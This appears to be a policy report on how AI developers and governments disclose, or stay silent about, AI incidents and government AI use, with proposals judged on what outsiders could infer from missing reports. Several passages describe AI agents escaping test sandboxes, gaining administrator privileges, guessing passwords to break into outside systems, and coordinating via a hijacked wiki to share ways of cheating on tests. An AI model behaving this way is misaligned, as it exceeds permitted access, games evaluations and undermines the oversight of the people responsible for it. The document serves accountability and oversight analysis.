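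Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company could miss incidents because, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations, it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Its three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. A developer with a real monitoring program can therefore find no incidents and honestly report none, even when some occurred.

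An incident inside a developer's own computers may have no outside victim. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a talk OpenAI researchers gave on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another in its test environments since May. On July 4 they caused a service outage, which led OpenAI to discover that they had gained administrator privileges. The company revoked the privileges, fixed the weakness and continued training. The public heard about it a month later, in an account of how the Hugging Face attack had developed. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have disclosed the July 4 outage.

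### Thresholds the companies chose

Google said it had stayed silent because the episode was not an example of "misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Its model had guessed passwords to websites it treated as part of the test, which Google called a case of mistaken identity. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had "acted appropriately".

OpenAI did not disclose at the time that, in May 2026, its agents had begun using DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), in late August two outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that OpenAI considered this misalignment,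 but similar to cases it had already disclosed.

According to these explanations, an incident might not appear because the developer does not consider it misalignment, as in Google's case, or because the developer considers it misalignment but not new, as in OpenAI's. Anthropic applied neither test. It published its incidents even though it, too, thought in July that they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

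After closer study, Anthropic changed its mind and concluded that its models had acted recklessly and had been biased toward believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were not. It now describes both as forms of misalignment and says it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. If Anthropic had disclosed only what it first classified as misalignment, it might have published nothing in July, and outsiders could not have challenged the classification. Google's classification of its own case relies on a similar claim about what the model believed.

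The wiki case also shows how hard it is to tell different kinds of silence apart afterwards. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wiki. A spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack. The spokesperson also denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

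On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI on the wiki, but would not say when. The public therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had informed the regulator before the Reuters story or only afterward, perhaps because of the press coverage. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer.

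In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks. Anthropic has said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with criteria for what it reports and when. Publishing even narrow criteria would help outsiders know which incidents a company's silence is supposed to rule out.

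### Who stayed silent, and who published a search

Two of the developers that Harmonious Discourse counted as silent in early August, Meta and Google, have since confirmed incidents. xAI, Mistral and the major Chinese developers appear to have published nothing similar, although a short notice in Chinese or French would be easy to miss.

Silence from Chinese companies needs separate treatment because they may report incidents to the state. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of the US nonprofit's comparison of companies, notes that Chinese AI firms are subject to several mandatory incident reporting rules. One requires generative AI providers to inform the authorities promptly when they detect illegal content or misuse. That wording doesn't obviously cover a model that leaves its test environment. Still, a Chinese developer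 that has published nothing may have filed reports with the government that foreigners will never see.

None of the silent developers appears to have reported a search that found nothing, which would be the closest thing to Alder's clean statement. The only negative findings come from companies that had already disclosed incidents. OpenAI gave a vague one on July 28, when it said it had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. It did not say how many records it had reviewed, and it added in the same update that its models had used exposed passwords to enter a few accounts on other services. The statement could be true even if OpenAI had also found a hijacked wiki, since anyone can edit a wiki.

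Anthropic gave much more detail. Its August 31 statement covered recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic reported that no model running inside its own sandbox tools had broken out to reach outside systems it was meant to stay away from. The company did find faulty settings that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The statement was useful because its scope was clear enough for readers to see that it did not cover tests run by vendors, where the known break-ins had occurred.

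Anthropic's first search of vendor-built tests was incomplete because the AI agents it used to select relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missed set, and the January incident, in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had an AI model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

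Finding the four known cases again shows that the search can detect such incidents. But with only four cases, a search that catches just 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding them all, so the result does not rule out a search that misses many. It may prove even less if Anthropic designed the search with those four cases in mind. The first stage also screened for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misconduct confined to Anthropic's internal systems. Even so, this is the most informative negative finding any developer published that year, because readers can estimate how much it might have missed.

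### What OpenAI let outsiders investigate

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The three took no payment, reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

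OpenAI allowed the investigators to study only the period from June 26 to July 13, although its own researchers had traced the agents' messages back to May. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked them to add about whether the test's design had contributed to the behavior. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company had investigated and responded. They also could not consider whether the attack was part of a pattern of similar incidents.

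The question about a broader pattern mattered most for interpreting OpenAI's silence. Reuters broke the wiki story nine days after the investigators published. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that US air crash investigators get.

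Those criticisms are fair, but the investigators handled the restrictions well. They listed the excluded topics, so a careful reader would not have mistaken the report for a complete history. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, so the investigators agreed to put a sentence at the top of the report indicating whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not describe. The published sentence says OpenAI had not. In one place, the text notes that OpenAI removed details of how a model had been trained and used. This is marked withholding, and the sentence at the top works somewhat like a canary. The approach improves on METR's earlier arrangement, which let companies leave a review without readers knowing.

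The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. When their first two days proved too short, OpenAI twice invited them back for more data. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

### Disclosure as advertising

Some critics suspected that the disclosures were partly marketing, because admitting that an unreleased model can find an unknown software flaw, escape from a sealed test and break into a well-defended company also advertises the model. Harmonious Discourse argues that this criticism is largely correct and that, more generally, when disclosure is optional, the public record will favor failures that make the models look powerful over failures that make the company look careless.

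OpenAI's July statement partly supports the critics. The company called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. The wiki, a neglected website where agents swapped tips for cheating, was much less flattering, and OpenAI did not volunteer it. But the two cases also differed in that Hugging Face had already announced its breach and was looking for the culprit, while nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been asking about the wiki until late August.

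Anthropic's disclosures fit the theory badly because they contained little that would impress a customer. Somebody had left an internet connection open, and its models got in through weak passwords and other basic techniques. In the most serious case, they reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and would cause developers problems with customers.

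Where the advertising effect does exist, an impressive incident brings publicity as well as blame. Developers then have less reason to hide it, so the absence of a report is better evidence that no such incident occurred. Dull and embarrassing failures, such as an unlocked database or an ignored alarm, bring no such benefit, so silence about them is less reassuring.

### Tests missing from published reports

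Developers leave out more than incidents. Their routine safety reports on new models include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Readers don't have a list of the tests the company ran, so a missing test is harder to notice than a missing report.

Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. The count covers only what companies reported, so it cannot show how many of the other four tested their models and withheld the results.

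Reports can also omit details that determine what a result means. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how hard companies pushed their models during testing. On some hacking tasks, Anthropic gave its model 30 attempts and OpenAI gave its model 12, and both counted a single success as a pass. The entries on repeated attempts and special tools are "None mentioned" for Google DeepMind and Meta and "No tests reported" for DeepSeek. Neither entry shows whether the company did the missing work without reporting it.

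A test result can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, independently each time, it has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. When a company reports a failure without stating the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak.

When a report omits a whole test, the most useful clue to the reason is how often the company normally runs it. Suppose that one result in five is alarming, and that a company publishes every reassuring result and withholds every alarming one. If it runs the test on half of its models, 50% of models have no published result because they weren't tested and 10% because the company withheld it, so one missing result in six was withheld. If it runs the test on 95% of its models, those figures become 5% and 19%, so almost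 four in five missing results were withheld. A company that drops a test after reporting it for several earlier models should therefore be asked why. The reason may be innocent, for instance that the test had become too easy to be informative.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. All three were also among the developers with no disclosed incident that summer. A company with weak safety practices is less likely to notice an incident, so the grades make these companies' silence less reassuring. But the grades are not independent evidence of hidden incidents, because graders have less to credit when a company publishes little, whatever it does in private.

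## How governments report on their own use and testing of AI

When a warrant canary disappears, readers learn that something has changed. Officials who answer "we can neither confirm nor deny" try to prevent this by giving the same answer whether or not there is a secret to keep. Governments use the phrase mostly for intelligence and police matters, but some publish lists of the AI systems they run for everyday purposes.

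### Neither confirm nor deny

In the United States, a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked the CIA, under the Freedom of Information Act, for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. An agency that withholds records under that law normally admits that it has them.

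An evasive answer protects a secret only if officials also give it when there is no secret. Suppose 1,000 people ask a police force whether it is investigating them, and it is investigating 20. If the force tells the other 980 "no", the 20 who get the evasive answer can infer that they are under investigation. If officers also give it to 98 of the 980, anyone who receives it has a 17% chance of being under investigation. The chance falls to 2% only if all 1,000 receive it, and anyone who knew the totals would have guessed 2% before asking. Officials also have to be consistent over time, because someone who heard "no" last year and gets the evasive answer this year has reason to think an investigation has begun.

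Giving everyone the same answer withholds harmless information from the public. In the example, 980 people could have received a truthful and harmless "no", and a journalist in their position can't establish that a rumored program doesn't exist. The answer also can't be false, so nobody can expose it as a lie, as they could a false nil report. An agency can therefore use it to hide a scandal as safely as to protect a spy. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a few intelligence operations, but they are harder to justify for software that sorts benefit claims, since knowing that the software exists helps hardly anyone evade it.

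### What a US agency must post when it has nothing to list

Most US agencies must publish a yearly inventory of the ways they use AI. An executive order created the inventories in 2020, Congress wrote them into law in 2022, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the details. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security systems and most basic and applied research.

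The rules require several nil reports, including one on waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, such as testing before deployment, for a particular risky use of AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, required an agency with no active waivers to say so publicly and to tell OMB. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced it in April 2025 and kept the requirement for a public statement.

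| What the agency doesn't have | What it must post |
|---|---|
| Any AI | A notice on its website that it uses none |
| AI that M-25-21 covers, in use or expected | A written determination, every two years until 2036 |
| Active waivers | A statement that it has none |
| Uses withheld from its public inventory | Nothing |

Agencies could easily overlook the statement that they have no waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the instructions for the latest round, gave them until April 3, 2026, to post a summary of each waiver but did not mention that statement. An agency with no waivers could follow the instructions and post nothing, and outsiders could not distinguish it from an agency that had missed the deadline.

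The guidance handles secrecy better. If an agency has waived safeguards for uses it keeps out of its public inventory, it must still publish the number of such uses and how many requirements it waived for each. Outsiders can therefore see that the agency is withholding these uses, and how many there are.

Some agencies do post nil statements. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Artificial Intelligence Notice* states that the agency has no "individually-reported" uses. Staff may still use AI, because the notice links to a list of common commercial tools that agencies may report collectively. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, stated in its *AI compliance plan* (2025) that it had issued no waivers so far. IMLS, the federal agency for museums and libraries, stated that it neither used nor planned to use covered AI, and promised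 to check again twice a year. Its statement cites M-24-10, so readers would need to check whether the agency has kept that promise under the new rules.

There appears to be no public count of how many agencies posted the required statements in the latest round. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 that documented individual uses. The other 15 might have submitted only a statement that they had no uses to report or a list of everyday tools, or the two counts might define an agency differently. OMB's combined file can't resolve this because each row is a use of AI, so agencies that honestly posted "none" and agencies that ignored the rule are both absent from it.

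Outsiders also had trouble telling which agencies were late. According to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, OMB had published its inventory guidance in earlier years but not this time, and the news site had to obtain a copy. The guidance gave agencies until December 2, 2025, to post their inventories, but the administration then moved the deadline to January 28 because of a government shutdown. In mid-December, a reader who found no inventory on an agency's website could not have known whether one was due.

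### Blank cells and vanished entries

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies labeled 445 of them "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' independent tally of OMB's file, finds no answer on testing before deployment for 318 of the 445. Agencies report an established way to appeal the AI's decisions for only 16. The tally records a blank as "not stated" rather than "no", because an agency that left a cell empty has not denied doing the work.

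Even that careful label covers both answers that were missing and answers that were not yet due. OMB requires the safeguard answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and some of the 318 are still in development. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. Most agencies' silence about deployed systems is therefore a reporting failure, though the safeguards may exist. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024. She thought the department might still be taking the same care, but the missing detail made her less confident.

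Agencies had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum safeguards by April 3, 2026. In July, FedScoop reported on uses at the Department of Homeland Security for which the department had earlier given no information about safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had happened between April and July. The department may have had safeguards all along and recorded them late. It may instead have switched the tools off for three months, as the rules required, or kept using them without safeguards.

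An agency can avoid the safeguard questions by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. Veterans Affairs classified 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classified 2 of its 447 that way. The health department also dropped the few uses it had marked for extra care a year earlier, including work with the software company Palantir on data about the parents and guardians of separated migrant children. FedScoop could not tell from the inventory whether the department was misclassifying its uses.

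Unlike the state incident laws, the inventory reveals some of these judgments. It has a separate label for uses that fall into a presumed high-impact category but that the agency decided were not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, 110 uses have this label. Agencies often explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test that Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called extremely narrow. She could criticize the test because agencies had to list the borderline cases. When a developer decides that an incident falls below California's threshold, that decision isn't listed anywhere.

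The number of AI uses an agency reports can change sharply when the scope of its inventory changes. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out. Anyone who took the 2024 list as a measure of NASA's AI would have missed most of it, even though NASA had not concealed anything. Agencies have also overcounted. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that two earlier inventories included tools the agencies later decided were not AI.

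When an AI use ends, OMB sensibly requires the agency to list it once more, as "retired", so that readers can tell a discontinued system from one the agency merely stopped mentioning. The 2025 file has 314 such entries, but readers can miss them. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes all 3,611 uses as active or planned.

But the retired label works only if readers can follow an entry from year to year, and OMB lets agencies delete the identification numbers from their public inventories. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and matched just over 1,000, about half of the 2,133 uses in the 2024 inventory. Some of the rest probably have new names. Others may have been removed because they no longer meet the criteria, and agencies are allowed to remove such entries without leaving a note.

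Agencies also mark withheld uses in different ways. The combined file has 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA, so a reader can count what is missing. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department instead attached a general notice that its inventory was incomplete because of legal restrictions on sharing information. A reader can't tell from that notice how many uses were left out. OMB's guidance forbids agencies to withhold a use in order to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can't check the reason for withholding a use if they don't know it was withheld.

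### Britain's published records

The UK has no comparable yearly inventory. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a separate record for each tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. Central government departments must take part, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages councils, police forces and others to do so. The guidance allows exemptions where a record might, for example, hamper law enforcement, harm a company's commercial interests or help people to game a system.

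Departments were slow to register their tools. In November 2024, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered one since the government announced in February that the standard would become compulsory. Reporters could not tell from the records alone whether departments had no tools or had not registered them, so they checked contracts and found public bodies buying AI. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that only 33 records were public. By then the National Audit Office, which audits central government, had asked 87 public bodies directly, and about a third said they were already using AI. A survey like this helps because a body with no tools has to answer "none".

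Publication has since sped up. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* has since collected 136 records from 73 public bodies, fewer than two each on average. The science and technology department and the Department for Work and Pensions have published the most.

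The government also promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool it had identified in its departments as of March that year. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that it did. The promise left out the many public bodies attached to departments. More importantly, it covered only the tools the government had identified, and that list doesn't seem to have been published, so outsiders can't tell how many tools should have a record.

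A department with no records may therefore have no tools, have only tools outside the standard's scope, have claimed an exemption, or have failed to write the record. Unlike the American rules, the British standard does not appear to require a nil statement. The blogger morganhalewriter writes in *The Compliance Cut* that the official documents don't specify any consequence for failing to publish. A yearly line from each department giving its number of tools, records and exemptions would take little work and would let readers tell most of these cases apart.

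### Which models have governments tested?

Governments publish less about the AI they test than about the AI they use. The main testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late 2024, the two published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (CAISI then had another name). CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so CAISI didn't need the developer to give it access.

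Neither institute appears to publish a list of every model it has tested, including those whose results stay private. When a model comes out without a government report, the institute may not have tested it, may have found nothing worth publishing, or may have found something alarming. Developers sometimes mention government tests in their own safety reports, so an outsider could compile a partial list, limited to the tests developers choose to mention. The British institute's incident report of August 2026 was unusually detailed, but it covered a test that had gone wrong, and a list of such cases would be a poor guide to the other tests.

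Governments have good reasons to keep some test results private. A report might show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards, and developers who expect unwelcome publicity may refuse access. Before release, even disclosing that a test took place can reveal that a model exists. That concern ends once the model is released, and the other two apply to the findings rather than to the date of the test. An institute could name the released models it had tested, and note which results it was withholding, without revealing much.

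The voluntary US pre-release review created in June 2026, which has a classified threshold, reveals even less. Harmonious Discourse reports that the framework was due at the start of August but had not appeared by August 4, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia met officials at the White House to discuss it. Much of the framework was to be classified.

If a developer releases a model and nobody mentions a review, outsiders can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold, the developer declined a review, officials reviewed the model and raised no objection, or officials objected and the developer released it anyway. Officials could keep the threshold secret and still publish yearly totals of reviews and refusals, at least if there were enough of both that the totals didn't identify a particular company.

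### An announcement that disappeared

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements under the Biden administration. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The story gives no reason for the removal.

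Officials may have removed the announcement because the agreements had collapsed, because they had published it too early, or because colleagues wanted to reword it. The page may also have gone missing when somebody reorganized the website. The story describes the removal as one of several mixed signals from an administration divided over regulating AI, which makes a political disagreement plausible, but it doesn't show who disagreed or about what. The executive order on early access to models came a month later, so the administration had evidently not given up on testing, though that doesn't settle whether these three agreements were still in force.

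The press release's removal is harder to interpret than a lapsed warrant canary because nobody had told readers what it would mean. A press release has no renewal date, and taking down the page that announced an agreement doesn't end the agreement. Readers who never saw the original would not know that anything was missing.

On the British government's website, officials who withdraw a publication can leave it online under a banner that gives the date of withdrawal and, usually, the reason. If the Commerce Department had used a banner reading "withdrawn for correction" or "agreements no longer in force", readers would have had much less to guess.

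## Incident-reporting proposals, judged by what outsiders could tell

Most proposals for AI incident reporting aim to get more incidents to someone who can act on them. A proposal can do that well and still leave outsiders unable to tell what a missing report means. Four questions help to judge how much outsiders could tell: whether a report is due even when nothing happens, whether outsiders know who owes reports, what gets published and when, and who checks compliance.

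### Research proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed three channels for reporting incidents. Organizations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could send in what they found. The federal government would set minimum standards for all three, and an independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. Dixon and Frase wanted several channels partly because voluntary reporting in US healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

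None of the three channels requires a report in a year without incidents. But Dixon and Frase also suggest collecting some data automatically, which could have a similar effect to requiring one. If a developer's systems sent an agency a daily count of security alerts, a missing count would stand out.

Several reporting channels also make silence easier to check, because one person's report can contradict another's silence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives an example from the US Federal Aviation Administration. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the agency's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from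 other sources.

The overlap between channels can be used to estimate how many incidents they all miss. Suppose developers report 20 AI incidents in a year, employees and customers report 10, and 5 appear in both sets. Developers have reported half of the incidents known from the other channel. If they also reported half of all incidents, there were about 40, and 15 of them were reported through neither channel. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that the channels are independent, but a spectacular incident tends to reach both, so the true total is probably higher. The method also can't identify which developers stayed silent, but a regulator could publish the estimate without revealing any single report.

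Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and sorted a designer's choices into seven dimensions: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next. The list is useful, but a legislator could settle all seven without deciding whether a developer must file anything in a year with no incidents to report.

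In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, recommended in 2024 that the government start incident reporting with its own use of AI. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* suggested adding incidents to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish a record for each significant tool. The proposal left open whether the public would see the incident reports. If the reports were public, these records would be a promising place for nil reports, because they exist whether or not anything has gone wrong. If each record had a compulsory line for incidents in the past year, public bodies would have to write "none" when there were none to report. This would not cover tools without a published record.

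Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, addressed the problem of thresholds in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Under the plan, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. The case would divide the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims, each with evidence. One might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the system and require changes at every relevant developer.

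This would make it harder to argue that an event fell below the threshold, because an official would compare the event with a claim the developer had already written instead of debating what counts as deception. But the developer writes the claims, and unless the agency could reject vague ones, few events would count as incidents. The plan also covers only publicly released systems, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

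The California report that preceded SB 53 considered who should have to report. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues warned that thresholds based on a developer's size, such as its headcount, could miss important companies, and thought that training compute might be the most attractive basis. But outsiders can't check compute as easily as headcount, so a compute threshold needs a register.

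Two later works start from SB 53. Arnold and Llerena focus on the flaws described earlier, while Singer and colleagues advise on carrying out the law, including how officials should triage information about incidents. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which must do that triage. Better triage would help the office respond to reports, but it would not let outsiders see which developers had filed any.

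The Social Science Research Council, a US research nonprofit, proposed in 2025 to use securities disclosure, the reports that listed companies must file for investors. Of the research proposals, this one builds on the rules that best help outsiders interpret silence. Annual reports are public and due on fixed dates, and anyone can look up which companies must file them. A company that will miss the deadline must file a public notice explaining why. US rules also generally require an answer to every item in the annual report, even if the answer is "none", and the chief executive and finance chief must certify the filing. If regulators added an item on AI incidents, every listed developer with none to report would have to say so publicly.

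The weakness is that securities law protects investors, so a company can leave out an incident that would not matter to them. The cyberattack data showed how often companies call an attack immaterial. A new item would also need its own definition of an incident, and it would not cover developers that haven't sold securities to the public, however powerful their models.

### Bills in Congress

No federal bill on frontier AI incidents has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

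The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed reporting rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and said the full text would follow, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

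The U.S. House of Representatives' July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would therefore have to report that a spy had quietly copied its model. The escape of OpenAI's models, which California found to be below its threshold, could well have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The penalty for a missing report could reach $1 million a day, even for a company with little revenue.

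The bill would also require several documents whether or not an incident occurs:

- Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.
- Every three months, or on another schedule the government accepted, it would send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of "an assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This wording leaves a developer less room than California's "any assessment" to skip a quarter.
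- The very largest developers would also hire a licensed verifier, which would inspect unredacted records and report to the department at least twice a year. The verifier would have to judge how well the company monitors risk and describe any limits on its own access.

None of these is a nil report, meaning a statement that a developer had no incidents to report. A public register would list the large developers that had filed a registration statement. The law would define "large" as having revenue above $50 million and spending at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller frontier developers would also have to report incidents, so the register would leave out some companies that could owe a report.

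Outsiders would see little of what the department received. From 2028, it would send Congress and the President a yearly report with anonymized information about any incidents it had reviewed, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish that report. The July version would also have overridden state incident-reporting laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If that version had passed, a wider definition might have brought in more reports while outsiders lost the yearly summaries that states must produce. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

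The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, takes a different approach. The Commerce Department would designate the models and developers covered, and developers would have seven days to report an incident. Reportable events include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, credible attempts to steal its weights, and near misses in which only luck or a third party prevented serious harm. The department could subpoena records and fine a developer up to $2 million a day.

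The bill may unintentionally give the department reason to question a developer that never files a report. When the department chooses which models to cover, it must give particular weight to whether a model can engage in reportable activity or carries a significant risk of it. Dangerous hacking and weapons capabilities are themselves reportable, so many designated developers would have to file at least one report simply because of what their models can do.

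Outsiders could not do the same. If the department designated developers by name, its published regulations would show which ones were covered, but the reports would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. The department would tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, within 48 hours if it involved an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise. The bill requires no public summary, so a journalist would learn less than under SB 53.

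Two newer proposals rely mainly on inspection and approval. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined it on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally.

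A licensing rule would change what readers can infer when nobody mentions a government review. Under the present voluntary scheme, the developer may have declined one. If approval were compulsory, the release of a covered model would show that officials had approved it, unless the developer had broken the law. Evaluators inside a company could catch incidents that its staff had missed or decided not to report. Neither arrangement would tell the public about an incident unless somebody published what the evaluators found. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start.

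Some checks may come without action by Congress. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies have to name their auditors publicly by then, outsiders could see on January 1, 2027, which companies had not named one.

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. A wider definition of an incident would bring the state more reports. But the law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports from public records requests, as the text on CounselStack shows. Unless the state also changed that exemption, outsiders would see the increase only in the yearly summaries.

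### What aviation gains from secrecy

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

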